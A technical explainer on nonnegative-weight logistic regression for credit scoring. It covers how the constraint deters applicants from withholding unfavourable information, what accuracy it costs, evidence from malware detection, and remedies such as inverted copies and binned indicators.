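Most users don't need to write their own training loop. SciPy, a Python library, includes L-BFGS-B, a quasi-Newton method that estimates the curvature from successive gradients and accepts bounds on each parameter. Only the feature weights need a lower bound of 0; the intercept is left unbounded. In R, the glmnet package fits logistic regression with lasso or ridge penalties and has a `lower.limits` argument that can be set to 0, which doesn't constrain the intercept.

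*A constrained iteratively reweighted least squares framework for generalised linear models* (Masselot, Nenon and colleagues, 2025) describes another R package, cirls. R's standard `glm()` function fits logistic regression by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. The package adds the constraints to each of these problems, so every intermediate set of weights satisfies them, and users can keep working with `glm()`. It handles any linear constraint, which is useful when only some features can be withheld.

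Weka, a collection of machine-learning tools, has a class called NonNegativeLogisticRegression. According to documentation hosted by Pentaho, it needs numeric inputs and two labels, and it treats the first label listed as the positive one. If a data file lists "reject" before "approve", the guarantee is reversed, because the nonnegative weights raise the probability of rejection and withholding a feature can only help an applicant. The documentation lists no option for a penalty. It also doesn't list support for missing inputs, so users should code blanks as 0 beforehand.

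The optimality test is worth running on the result from any software, with the gradient of any penalty included. Some solvers satisfy constraints only up to a small numerical error, so a weight such as −0.0000001 should be set to zero before the model is used.

### Sign constraints as regularisation

Statisticians have studied nonnegative weights for reasons unrelated to withholding. A model with many features and few training cases tends to fit noise, and the usual remedy is a penalty whose strength someone has to choose. Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, showed that in linear regression a sign constraint can do this job with nothing to tune. Under his conditions, the total error in the weights is at most proportional to

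$$s\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $s$ is the number whose true weight isn't zero, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $n$ is the number of cases. Going from 100 features to 10,000 raises this bound by only about 40%. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, independently found that the constraint can be about as effective as an explicit penalty when the features have suitable properties.

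The main requirement is that features with nonnegative weights can't cancel each other out. This holds if the average product of every pair of features is clearly above zero. Nonnegative inputs seem to meet this condition almost automatically in Meinshausen's model, which has no intercept. With a free intercept, least squares gives the same weights as with centred features, so the average products become covariances. These can easily be negative, for example between owning a home and renting one. A lender should therefore expect the most benefit when its features are positively correlated, as savings and income usually are.

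Meinshausen tested the method on 1,000 simulated networks, where the task was to locate faulty internal nodes from losses measured at the edges. Adding a limit on the size of the weights generally made the results worse.

Koike and Tanoue extended the theory to logistic regression. They simulated 100 cases at a time with between 20 and 1,000 features and compared the sign constraint with a lasso whose penalty they chose by cross-validation. The constraint did better relative to the lasso as the correlation between features increased, and it tended to outperform the lasso when the correlation was close to 1 and only three features mattered. However, all the true weights in the simulation were 0 or 1, so the constraint never excluded the correct weights. A lender that imposes the constraint to deter withholding can't be sure that the true weights are nonnegative.

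Masselot and colleagues examined what happens when the constraint is wrong. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting in a linear model with two features, one of which was constrained to have a nonnegative weight. The constraint adds bias but reduces variance. With 500 cases, it lowered the overall error even when the true weight was −0.3, but raised it when the weight was much more negative. When the true weight was well above zero, the constrained and ordinary fits were nearly the same. The invented lender's "late payments" weight of −2.2 is about 15 standard errors below zero, so the lender can't expect forcing it to zero to improve accuracy.

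They also warn that the usual formulas for standard errors and confidence intervals don't apply to constrained weights, so their package simulates from a normal distribution restricted to the permitted values. Counting parameters is also harder, because subtracting one for every binding constraint can overstate how much simpler the model has become. This favours overly complex models in comparisons based on measures such as the Akaike information criterion.

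Some recent methods use nonnegative weights without deterring withholding. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (2025) introduces uniLasso, which first fits a separate model to each feature and then combines their predictions using a lasso with nonnegative weights. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025), uniLasso used less than half as many features as the ordinary lasso to predict coronary heart disease, with a test error 0.001 lower. Each feature's final weight is either zero or has the same sign as in its separate model, so a feature that counts against applicants on its own can keep its negative weight, and the lender's late payers would still gain by leaving the field blank.

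*CLASSO* (2026) presents an algorithm for the lasso under linear constraints and tests it on diabetes data. One test requires every weight to be nonnegative, and another requires only their sum to be nonnegative. Only the first constraint would deter withholding, because weights of 2 and −1 satisfy the second but still give applicants a reason to hide the feature with weight −1.

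## What is lost when a feature counts against the applicant

The constraint holds the weight on "late payments" at zero, so the hypothetical lender's model approves everyone and is right 60% of the time. The ordinary model is no more accurate once late payers leave the field blank. The constraint therefore removes the reason to withhold but doesn't improve any decisions.

The constraint does improve the estimates, though. Once late payers withhold the feature, the ordinary model gives everyone an 80% chance of repaying and has an average log loss of 0.778, compared with 0.673 for the constrained model, which estimates 60%. A lender that sets interest rates or reserves by expected losses would do better with the constrained model, even though both approve the same people.

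Most of the drop from 76%, the ordinary model's accuracy when everyone reports, is avoidable. The truthful rule that approves only people who report a record without late payments is right about 720 applicants. It approves 360 who would repay, and rejects 280 late payers and 80 people without a record, none of whom would repay. No truthful rule that uses only this feature does better, so truthfulness itself accounts for 4 points of the drop. The other 12 points are lost because a model with nonnegative weights can't use the feature as it is currently coded.

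### Correlation with the label doesn't settle the weight

Krishnaswamy and colleagues write that the model has to ignore a feature that is negatively correlated with the positive label. That is true of the lender's model, which has only one feature. When features are correlated with each other, the model may use a feature that is negatively correlated with the label or ignore one that is positively correlated with it. Whether the model uses a feature depends on whether the feature counts for or against an applicant once the other features are taken into account.

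Linear regression shows this with little arithmetic. Suppose a lender predicts how much of a loan each applicant will pay back, using the number of earlier loans she repaid in full and the number she took out. Everyone has both values, and all the variables are standardised. (Shifting the inputs back above zero, as the guarantee requires, would change only the intercept.) Loans repaid have a correlation of $r_1=0.6$ with the outcome, loans taken have a correlation of $r_2=0.3$, and the two features have a correlation of $\rho=0.8$ with each other. The unconstrained weights are

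$$b_1=\frac{r_1-\rho r_2}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{0.6-0.24}{0.36}=1.0,\qquad b_2=\frac{r_2-\rho r_1}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{0.3-0.48}{0.36}=-0.5$$

People who have taken out many loans have usually repaid many, so the number of loans taken out correlates positively with the outcome. But among people who have repaid the same number, those who took out more have more unpaid loans. The free model explains $b_1r_1+b_2r_2=0.45$ of the variance in the outcome. The constrained model has to drop the number of loans taken out. The weight on loans repaid becomes 0.6, and the explained variance falls to 0.36.

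Now suppose the two features are savings and monthly rent. Savings again have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, while rent has a correlation of −0.3 with the outcome and −0.8 with savings. The formula gives rent a weight of (−0.3 + 0.48)/0.36 = +0.5. People with high rents tend to save less and repay less, but someone who has saved as much as her neighbour while paying a higher rent is a better risk. The constrained model keeps rent despite its negative correlation with the outcome, and loses nothing, because both unconstrained weights are positive.

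A lender that screened its features by correlation before training would therefore discard rent and keep loans taken. The early rounds of training can mislead in the same way. With a step size of 0.5 and both weights starting at zero, the weight on loans taken rises to 0.15 in the first round, before the model has made much use of loans repaid, and is back at zero after the fourth.

Correlations do settle whether the model ends up with no features at all. If every weight is zero, the model gives everyone the average rate $\bar y$, and the gradient for feature $i$ is

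$$g_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j(\bar y-y_j)\,x_{ji}=-\operatorname{cov}(x_i,y)$$

At the optimum, no zero weight can have a negative gradient. So all the weights are zero, and the model treats everyone alike, only if no feature is positively correlated with the label.

### Why deleting negative weights is worse

Deleting the negative weight from the lender's ordinary model left the intercept too high. In a model with several features, deleting a negative weight can also leave the other weights wrong, as the example with earlier loans shows.

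| Method | Weight on loans repaid | Weight on loans taken | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free fit | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| Constrained fit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Free fit, negative weight deleted | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The weight of 1.0 on loans repaid was right only alongside the −0.5. Without that offset, the weight is too large, and the model's average squared error is 1 − 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 0.8. Refitting the model after the deletion would bring the explained variance back to 0.36. With more features, even refitting can fall short of the best nonnegative fit, because a feature with a negative weight in the free fit may need a positive one once another such feature is removed.

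### The loss on credit data

In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' experiments with all features available, a fifth of the values missing and nobody withholding values, IC-LR was less accurate than ordinary logistic regression by 0.4 percentage points on the Australian data, 0.9 on the German, 6.9 on the Taiwanese and 12.2 on the Polish. These gaps don't reflect the constraint alone, because the ordinary model filled blanks with averages and IC-LR didn't, and the published training algorithm has the errors described earlier.

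On the Polish data, which consists of company accounts, IC-LR did slightly worse with all 64 features (60.7%) than with four (63.9%), while ordinary logistic regression improved from 71.4% to 72.9%. Few of the features obviously count against a company. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, which appears to use another year of the same accounts, Koklev (2025) judged that a higher value should reduce the risk of bankruptcy for 36 of the 64 features and increase it for only five. Overlap between features may explain part of IC-LR's loss, because a profit ratio that favours a company on its own can count against it once the model includes a similar ratio.

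Koklev mainly studied boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. He restricted the direction in which some features could move the prediction, for instance so that more late payments couldn't lower the predicted risk of default, and measured the change in AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With XGBoost, a widely used package, imposing the correct directions reduced the AUC by an average of 0.9% of its value across five datasets.

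As a check, he also reversed all the directions, so that more late payments couldn't *raise* the estimated risk. Nonnegative weights do something similar to a feature that counts against the applicant, because the model can only use it the wrong way round or not at all. The average loss was 8.6%, but it was 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers in which five of the six constrained features are bad signs. A loss of that size would lower an AUC of 0.85 to 0.67. On the German data the loss was 2.5%, which could have been due to chance.

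In the experiment with correct directions, the model lets late payments lower an applicant's score, so she can still gain by hiding them. The experiment's much more encouraging result therefore doesn't show how much is lost by deterring withholding.

### Evidence from malware detection

Most research on the drawbacks of monotonic models concerns malware, where the positive label means "malicious". Unlike an applicant, an attacker wants the negative label. Attackers can easily add harmless-looking features to a malicious program, but it is hard for them to remove the features that make it work. Defenders can respond with a model in which adding a feature never lowers the score. In logistic regression this again means nonnegative weights, and the drawback is that the model can't treat anything an attacker could add as evidence that a program is harmless.

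Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, tested the idea with boosted trees on over 1.1 million programs. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 scans from before the date and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotonic model detected 61.9% of malware while raising false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. An unrestricted model detected 74.6% with false alarms on 0.9%. The gap in detection averaged about 13 points and ranged from 8 to 20 across the five dates. The constraint accounts for only part of this gap, because the researchers also left about half of the 200,000 features out of the monotonic model, mostly ones a malware writer could easily change in either direction.

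Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to isolating the effect of the constraint. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression, each with and without nonnegative weights, on the same two million files and tested them on 80,000 others. They also trained logistic regressions to detect spam in two collections of emails, using the presence or absence of 10,000 common words. Recall in the table is the share of malware or spam that the model detected.

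| Task and model | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, nonnegative | Recall, free | Recall, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, neural network | 94.1% | 89.4% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Malware, logistic regression | 95.5% | 91.1% | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Spam 2006, logistic regression | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Spam 2007, logistic regression | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

The spam filters are the models most similar to IC-LR, since they are logistic regressions with 0/1 inputs and nonnegative weights. About two-thirds of the 2006 emails are spam, so a filter that called everything spam would be right about 66% of the time. The constrained 2006 filter improved on that baseline by only slightly more than half as much as the unconstrained one. But an attacker who knew the model could defeat the unconstrained filters every time.

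Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, reported a loss of accuracy that looks much smaller. On 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious, his neural network missed 6.29% of malware with or without the constraint, and false alarms rose from 0.21% to 0.75% of harmless apps. Because harmless apps are so numerous, this rise reduces the share of alarms that are correct from about 95% to about 85% at the dataset's own mix.

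In a blog post that seems to date from 2019, Microsoft said it had been running monotonic logistic regression models in its antivirus service since late 2018. These models detected less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it used them alongside the ordinary ones. On about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. The company didn't publish error rates.

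More recent work finds that the loss in performance remains large for models of these older types. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The researchers trained each detector on the first year, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Making the detectors monotonic lowered the score from 30.5 to 23.6 for a linear model, from 38.1 to 23.9 for boosted trees and from 37.5 to 13.1 for a neural network. The score for their own design, which constrains only the last stage of a network, fell from 48.1 to 38.4.

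They also counted cases that no monotonic detector could get right. With a vocabulary of 10,000 features, 32% of malware could not score higher than some harmless app, apparently because that app had all the same features. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with no limit on the vocabulary. Most of the monotonic detectors improved with 100,000 features, but the linear one didn't, so collecting more data may not make up for the constraint in a lender's nonnegative logistic regression.

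### What carries over to withholding

Malware detection and lending pose the same statistical problem. Malware writers can add features to try to lower their score, and loan applicants can withhold features to try to raise theirs. Neither tactic works if the model's inputs and weights are nonnegative. This constraint can also cause the same kind of loss in both fields. If the figures from Incer and colleagues carried over to lending, the constraint would reduce the share of good applicants approved from 75% to 62% for a lender that accepted about 1% of bad ones.

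The size of the loss in malware detection doesn't carry over to lending, because the constraint removes different evidence in each. A malware detector can no longer use signs that a program is harmless, but it keeps the signs that a program is malicious, which are hard to remove from a working program. A lender can no longer use signs that an applicant is a bad risk, such as a late payment, because the applicant loses nothing by hiding them. Koklev's reversed constraints suggest that these signs can be among the most informative features in credit data, so the loss could be larger in lending than the malware studies indicate.

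A lender can recode more of its features than a malware detector can. Incer and colleagues had one type of feature that behaves like an applicant's data, the digital signature of a trusted software company. A malware writer can strip such a signature from a program but can't easily obtain one. The researchers coded the feature as 1 when the signature was absent, so a signed program gets a lower malware score and nobody gains by removing the signature. They couldn't do this with ordinary harmless-looking features, which anyone can add. In the withholding model, applicants can't add or alter any value, so a lender can code every feature the way the researchers coded the signature. It can safely reward an applicant for reporting a clean record, provided that leaving the record blank doesn't earn the same reward.

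Running an ordinary model alongside the monotonic one, as Microsoft did, doesn't transfer well to lending. Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either model flagged it, and detected 73% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, nearly as much as the ordinary model alone. Attackers could still cut detection by 17 percentage points by evading the ordinary model. A lender using the equivalent rule would approve only applicants whom both models approve. The invented lender's constrained model approves everyone, so the ordinary model would make every decision, and all 400 late payers would again leave the field blank.

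### Finding out what a model has lost

A model builder can measure the loss before any applicant sees the model. The first step is to fit the same features, in the same coding, with and without the constraint, and compare the two models on held-out data with everyone reporting. The comparison should include log loss as well as accuracy, since a model can lose much information without moving many people across the threshold. For the invented lender, the constraint raises log loss from 0.545 to 0.673. The unconstrained model's accuracy is only a benchmark, because the lender couldn't maintain it once applicants began to withhold features.

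The next step is to list every feature with a weight of zero, together with its gradient at the constrained optimum. A gradient near zero means that the feature would add little even if its weight were free. A large positive gradient means that the model would use the feature against applicants if it could. Raw gradients depend on units, so a feature measured in dollars has a gradient 1,000 times as large as the same feature in thousands of dollars. A fairer ranking uses the approximate fall in log loss from freeing one weight:

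$$\text{gain}_i\approx\frac{g_i^2}{2h_i},\qquad h_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)(x_{ji}-\hat x_{ji})^2$$

Here $\hat x_{ji}$ is the value of feature $i$ that a linear regression predicts from the features with positive weights, with each applicant weighted by $p_j(1-p_j)$. For "late payments" there are no such features, so the prediction is the average, 0.4. The gradient is 0.12 and $h$ is 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0576, which gives an estimated gain of 0.125, compared with a true gain of 0.128. The estimates for several features shouldn't be added together, because the features may carry the same information.

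It also helps to note each zeroed feature's correlation with the label. Most reviewers would expect the model to drop "late payments", which has a negative correlation. But a reviewer who looks only for obvious bad signs will miss a feature like "loans taken", which has a positive correlation. If the accuracy gap is small, the lender can leave all the zeroed features as they are. If it is large, the features with the largest estimated gains are the ones to recode first.

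## Recovering the loss with inverted copies

A lender can make use of a feature that counts against applicants by adding a second input that runs in the opposite direction. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call this an inverted copy. For a feature $x$ that runs from 0 to an upper bound $\lambda$, the copy is

$$c=\begin{cases}\lambda-x & \text{if the applicant reports } x\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is missing}\end{cases}$$

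(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty strength, which shares its symbol.) If $\lambda$ is 10, someone with three late payments has an input of 3 and an inverted copy of 7. Someone with ten late payments has 10 and 0, and someone who leaves the field blank has 0 and 0. The model uses both inputs. Neither is ever negative, and both become 0 when an applicant withholds the feature, so with nonnegative weights, withholding it still can't raise her score.

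### What a feature and its copy can represent

Let $a$ be the weight on the feature and $b$ the weight on its copy. A reported value then contributes

$$ax+b(\lambda-x)=b\lambda+(a-b)x$$

This is a straight line from $b\lambda$ at $x=0$ to $a\lambda$ at $x=\lambda$. Both endpoint values are nonnegative because both weights are. Conversely, any line with nonnegative values $p$ at 0 and $q$ at $\lambda$ comes from the weights $b=p/\lambda$ and $a=q/\lambda$. The slope $a-b$ can have either sign, whereas the feature alone could only produce lines that rise from zero.

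A blank contributes 0, so the model's only restriction is that it can't score a blank above the worst reported value, which no safe additive score can do either. A model with copies can therefore represent every safe score that is linear in each feature. In the earlier example with loans repaid and loans taken, where everyone has both values, a copy of loans taken would restore the weight of −0.5 and raise the explained variance from 0.36 back to 0.45. A copy doesn't help when middling values are best, since the contribution is still a straight line. Binned indicators can handle that case, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues found they did better in practice.

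An inverted copy carries the same information as a missing-value flag. If $m$ is 1 for a blank and 0 otherwise, and blanks in $x$ count as 0, then $c=\lambda(1-m)-x$. Without limits on the weights, a model with the copy and a model with the flag would produce exactly the same scores. The limits $a\ge0$ and $b\ge0$ translate into two conditions on the flag's weight $\gamma$ and the feature's slope $s$:

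$$\gamma\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma\le\lambda s$$

Someone who prefers flags can fit the model in this form with software that accepts general linear constraints, such as cirls.

Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022), in *The Missing Indicator Method*, worked out what flags do when their weights are unrestricted. In linear regression with one feature, the model's prediction for anyone with a blank is the average outcome among people with blanks. A model with a copy makes the same prediction if that average is no higher than either end of the fitted line. Otherwise it has to give blanks and the worst reported value the same prediction, at some level in between.

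### The loan example with a copy

For the invented lender, $\lambda$ is 1 and the copy equals 1 for "no late payment" and 0 otherwise. People without a record repay more often (60%) than people with late payments (30%), so the model has to treat the two groups alike. Of the 600 people in these groups, 240 would repay, so the intercept is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. The copy's weight is 2.603, which raises the log-odds for applicants with clean records to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. The original "late payments" input keeps a weight of zero.

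| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Late payments | Copy | Score | Estimated probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 400 | 360 | 0 | 1 | 2.197 | 90% | approve |
| Late payments | 400 | 120 | 1 | 0 | −0.405 | 40% | reject |
| No payment record | 200 | 120 | 0 | 0 | −0.405 | 40% | reject |

These weights pass the optimality test. The gradients for the intercept and the copy are zero. The model predicts 160 repayments among late payers, but only 120 would repay, so the gradient for "late payments" is (160 − 120)/1,000 = 0.04. A positive gradient is allowed here because the weight is zero.

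The model now makes the same decisions as the truthful rule that approves only people who report a clean record, so its accuracy is 72%. A late payer who leaves the field blank still scores −0.405 and gains nothing. The result depends on the negative intercept, so the clipping in the published algorithm would undo it.

Adding the inverted copy lowers the log loss from 0.673 to 0.534. This is slightly below the ordinary model's 0.545 when everyone reports, although the ordinary model makes more correct decisions. The ordinary model groups people without a record with those who have clean records, while the new model groups them with late payers.

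Scoring a blank amounts to filling in a value for it. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020) shows that, in a linear model, one can calculate the best constant to fill in by fitting the model to zero-filled inputs plus flags. A logistic model's score for a blank can be converted to a filled-in value in the same way. In the lender's unrestricted model with a flag, a clean record scores 2.2, late payments score −0.8 and a blank scores 0.4, the score a value of about 0.6 would get. The truthful model fills in 1, the worst value. When the slope is negative, a model with a copy fills in $\lambda b/(b-a)$, which is never better for the applicant than $\lambda$.

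### Why 72% is the limit

A rule based on this one feature approves or rejects each of three possible reports: no late payment, late payments and a blank. That gives eight possible rules. A truthful rule that approves a blank must approve everyone, because anyone can leave the field blank. A truthful rule that rejects blanks can approve or reject each of the other two reports. Five of the eight rules are therefore truthful.

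| No late payment | Late payments | Blank | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | approve | 600 |
| approve | approve | reject | 560 |
| approve | reject | reject | 720 |
| reject | approve | reject | 240 |
| reject | reject | reject | 400 |

The other three rules approve a blank but reject at least one reported value. Once applicants know such a rule, everyone it would reject leaves the field blank, so it approves all 1,000. So no rule, truthful or not, can be more than 72% accurate with this feature when applicants withhold.

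The copy has therefore recovered all 12 points lost to the coding. The lender is still four points below the ordinary model's 76% because it has removed the incentive to withhold. This difference comes entirely from the 200 people without a record, since approving them is right 120 times and rejecting them only 80 times. A better training method or a better transformation of the same feature can't close the gap. The lender would need other information, either about those 200 people or from a source that applicants don't control.

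The best truthful rule also depends on how many people have no record. If there were more than 800 of them and 60% still repaid, more than half of the late payers and people with no record, taken together, would repay. The best truthful rule and the model with the copy would then both approve everyone. The copy would still improve the estimated probabilities, because people with clean records would score higher than everyone else.

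### Filling in blanks too early

The easiest mistake to make is filling blanks with 0 before calculating the copy. The copy of a blank is then $\lambda-0=\lambda$, the highest possible value, so applicants who report nothing get the same score as those with a clean record.

In the loan example, 600 applicants now have a copy of 1 and 400 have a copy of 0. With an intercept of −0.8 and a weight of 2.2 on the copy, the fit can give clean records and blanks a score of 1.4 and late payers a score of −0.8, the same as in the ordinary model. All the feature weights are nonnegative, and accuracy is 76% as long as everyone reports, so neither the weights nor an ordinary test reveals the error. Once applicants know the formula, accuracy drops to 60% as before.

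An accuracy of 76% should itself raise suspicion here, since no truthful rule exceeds 72%. With many features that limit is hard to calculate, and checking the inputs is simpler. A feature and its copy should add up to $\lambda$ if the value was reported and to 0 if it was left blank.

Blanks have to stay marked as missing until the software has calculated the copy. Common tools such as scikit-learn's *MinMaxScaler* make this easy. It can rescale each feature to between 0 and 1, ignoring missing values when it finds the feature's minimum and maximum and leaving them missing in its output. The lender can subtract that output from 1 to get the copy and only then set the blanks in both columns to 0.

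### Choosing the upper bound

A value above $\lambda$ makes the copy negative. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10, the largest number of late payments in the training data, and the copy has a weight of 0.3 while the original feature has a weight of zero. A new applicant with 14 late payments has a copy of −4, which contributes −1.2 to her score. She raises her score by 1.2 if she leaves the field blank.

scikit-learn takes its range from the training data and by default doesn't limit new values to it. In an example from its documentation, a feature ran from −1 to 1 in training, and a new value of 2 becomes 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy would be −0.5. Setting the option `clip=True` cuts the scaled value to 1 and the copy to 0, which restores the guarantee. The documentation warns that clipping can distort the distribution of new data. For the lender, this means that it can no longer distinguish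 between applicants above the bound.

A very high bound avoids clipping but can force a very low score on applicants who leave their debt blank. Suppose most applicants have debts of between $0 and $50,000, and one owes $2 million. Among people who report their debts, the best score falls from 1.0 with no debt to −1.0 at $50,000, or by 0.04 for every thousand dollars. With a bound of $50,000, a blank can score at most −1.0. With a bound of $2 million, the line continues to 1.0 − 0.04 × 2,000 = −79, so a blank can score at most −79.

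If some people with blanks repay, their score of −79 produces a very large log loss, so training will flatten the line. To keep blanks at −1.0 and debt-free applicants at 1.0, the score may fall by only 0.001 per thousand dollars. The difference between no debt and a debt of $50,000 then shrinks from 2.0 to 0.05, which makes the feature almost useless. Rescaling doesn't help, because dividing the feature and its copy by 2,000 leaves the possible lines unchanged. With a ridge penalty, rescaling can make the problem worse, because ordinary debts then occupy only a fortieth of the scale and need a much larger weight to have the same effect.

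When a feature has a natural maximum, such as 100% for a share, and ordinary values come close to it, that maximum is a good bound. Otherwise the lender can set a cap near the top of the usual range, choose among a few candidates by cross-validation, and apply the same cap in training and in use:

```
if x is missing:
    original = 0
    copy     = 0
else:
    x        = min(max(x, lower), upper)
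    original = x - lower
    copy     = upper - x
```

The lower limit matters as well, because a value below it would make the original input negative.

### Training data without blanks

If every training record contains the feature, then $x+c=\lambda$ for everyone. The feature, its copy and the intercept are collinear, which means that one of them is redundant. Adding any amount $t$ to both weights and subtracting $t\lambda$ from the intercept leaves every score in the training data unchanged:

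$$(\beta_0-t\lambda)+(a+t)x+(b+t)(\lambda-x)=\beta_0+ax+b(\lambda-x)$$

The score for a blank does fall by $t\lambda$, because it equals the intercept when this is the only feature. The data therefore determine the scores for reported values but not the penalty for a missing one. The results of Van Ness and colleagues assume a condition that excludes this case, since a flag that is 0 in every record has no identifiable weight.

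Suppose the lender trains only on the 800 applicants who have a payment record. If the intercept starts at the overall log odds and both weights start at zero, gradient descent ends with an intercept of −0.85, so a blank scores the same as late payments. If the intercept starts at zero and both weights start at 5, it ends with an intercept of −2.88. The two models give the same predictions for all 800 applicants, but for someone with a blank, a group missing from the training data, the first gives a 30% chance of repaying and the second about 5%.

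Both models are truthful. A small ridge or lasso penalty on the weights of a feature and its inverted copy removes the ambiguity, because lowering both weights by the same amount reduces the penalty without affecting the fit. The smaller weight ends at zero, and a blank then gets the same score as the worst reported value. This is the most lenient treatment of a blank that still deters withholding.

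Training data often has no blanks only because an analyst deleted the incomplete records. The lender should keep those records, because without them it would reject people with no payment record, however many there were and however reliably they repaid.

When blanks are rare, the data determine their score, but gradient descent can take a long time to find it. This happens when people with blanks do worse than people with the worst reported value, so that both weights have to be positive. With a 0/1 feature that is missing in one record out of 1,000, each step closes at most about 1/6,000 of the remaining gap in the direction that changes only the score for a blank. If a fifth of the values are missing, a step can close up to about 1/27. The stopping rule can also end training too soon. One record in 1,000 can't move the average gradient by more than 0.001, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the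 algorithm would accept any score for a blank once the reported values fit well. The tolerance should be far smaller than the share of missing values, or the lender can use a method that takes curvature into account, such as L-BFGS-B.

### Which features to copy

Copying every feature doubles the number of inputs. Van Ness and colleagues found that flags improve predictions when missingness is related to the outcome, but that many uninformative flags can cause overfitting in data with many features. They suggest adding a flag only if a statistical test links a feature's blanks to the label. That test isn't suitable for choosing which features to copy, because a copy also gives the feature a negative slope. "Late payments" would need an inverted copy even if people without a record repaid at the average rate.

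The gradient for the copy's own weight, $g_c$, is a better guide. The lender calculates it after fitting the model without the copy. If $g_c$ is negative, giving the copy a positive weight would reduce the loss. For the copy of "late payments", $g_c$ is (240 − 360)/1,000 = −0.12, because the model without the copy predicts 240 repayments among the 400 people with clean records and 360 of them would repay. If $g_c$ is zero or positive, adding this copy alone can't improve the fit. This can happen even with a feature that counts against applicants, if people with blanks repay so often that scoring them below everyone who reports would increase the loss by more than the feature would reduce it.

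## Recovering the loss with binned indicators

A feature and its inverted copy can only add up to a straight line, so they can't favour a middle value over both extremes. Binned indicators can. The lender divides the feature's possible values into ranges and gives each range its own input:

$$z_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the applicant reports a value in range } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

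An applicant who reports a value has a 1 for exactly one range, and an applicant who leaves the field blank has a 0 for all of them. Reporting a value in range $k$ therefore adds the weight $w_k$ to the score, while a blank adds nothing. If no weight is negative, withholding the feature can't raise the score. The weights don't depend on each other, so the score can rise, fall or do both as the value increases across the ranges.

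Indicators also work for categorical features. The lender can't invert housing status by subtracting it from an upper bound, because its categories have no numerical order, but the lender can give each category its own indicator.

Bins add nothing new to a feature with only two values. In the loan example, the "late payments" indicator is the original feature and the "no late payment" indicator is its inverted copy, so accuracy stays at 72%.

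### A shape that no straight line fits

Credit use is the share of a borrower's credit limit that she has drawn. Heavy use is a bad sign, but Poretschkin (2026) points out in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that very low use can be one too. Suppose a second invented lender has 1,000 applicants, with 250 in each group below.

| Credit use | Would repay | Actual rate | Weight | Score | Estimated probability | Decision |
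|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 175 | 70% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 70% | approve |
| 1–30% | 225 | 90% | 2.28 | 2.20 | 90% | approve |
| Over 30% | 100 | 40% | 0 | −0.08 | 48% | reject |
| Missing | 140 | 56% | 0 | −0.08 | 48% | reject |

Without the constraint, the model would score heavy users below people with blanks, so heavy users would leave the field empty. The constrained model pools the two groups by giving heavy use a weight of zero. Of their 500 members, 240 (48%) would repay, so the intercept is ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08. The other two weights raise the log-odds to match their groups' actual repayment rates. The model predicts 120 repayments among heavy users, but only 100 would repay, so the gradient of the loss for that weight is (120 − 100)/1,000 = 0.02. Zero is therefore the optimal weight, because the gradient is positive and raising the weight would increase the loss.

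The model classifies 660 applicants correctly. No truthful rule using this feature does better, because a truthful rule that approves applicants who leave the feature blank has to approve everyone, which is correct for only 640.

An inverted copy would get the order of the groups wrong. Suppose everyone in the middle group uses 15% of her limit, every heavy user uses 60%, and the upper bound is also 60%. The best fit with a copy estimates an 81% chance of repayment at 0% use, 75% at 15% use, and 50% for heavy users and blanks. At the usual threshold it makes the same decisions as the bins. But a lender that required an 80% chance of repayment would approve people at 0% use, who repay 70% of the time, and reject people at 15% use, who repay 90% of the time. The log loss is 0.608 with the copy and 0.580 with the bins.

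Real scorecards contain such shapes. A scorecard that Poretschkin built from the Give Me Some Credit data gives −3 points for no property loans, 3 for one or two, −1 for three and −8 for four or more. In the same scorecard, points fall steadily as credit use rises, but this is weak evidence against a dip at zero, because the method required the points to fall and the lowest range combined 0% with everything up to 10%.

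### Choosing the ranges

The simplest methods cut a feature into ranges of equal width or into ranges with equal numbers of people. With equal widths, a single outlier can make the ranges so wide that nearly everyone falls into the same one. Neither method uses repayment outcomes, so a range may combine good and bad risks.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues used a method by the computer scientists Fayyad and Irani, which looks for cuts that separate the labels. It measures how mixed a group's labels are by their entropy. If a share $p$ of the group has the positive label, the entropy is

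$$\text{Ent}=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

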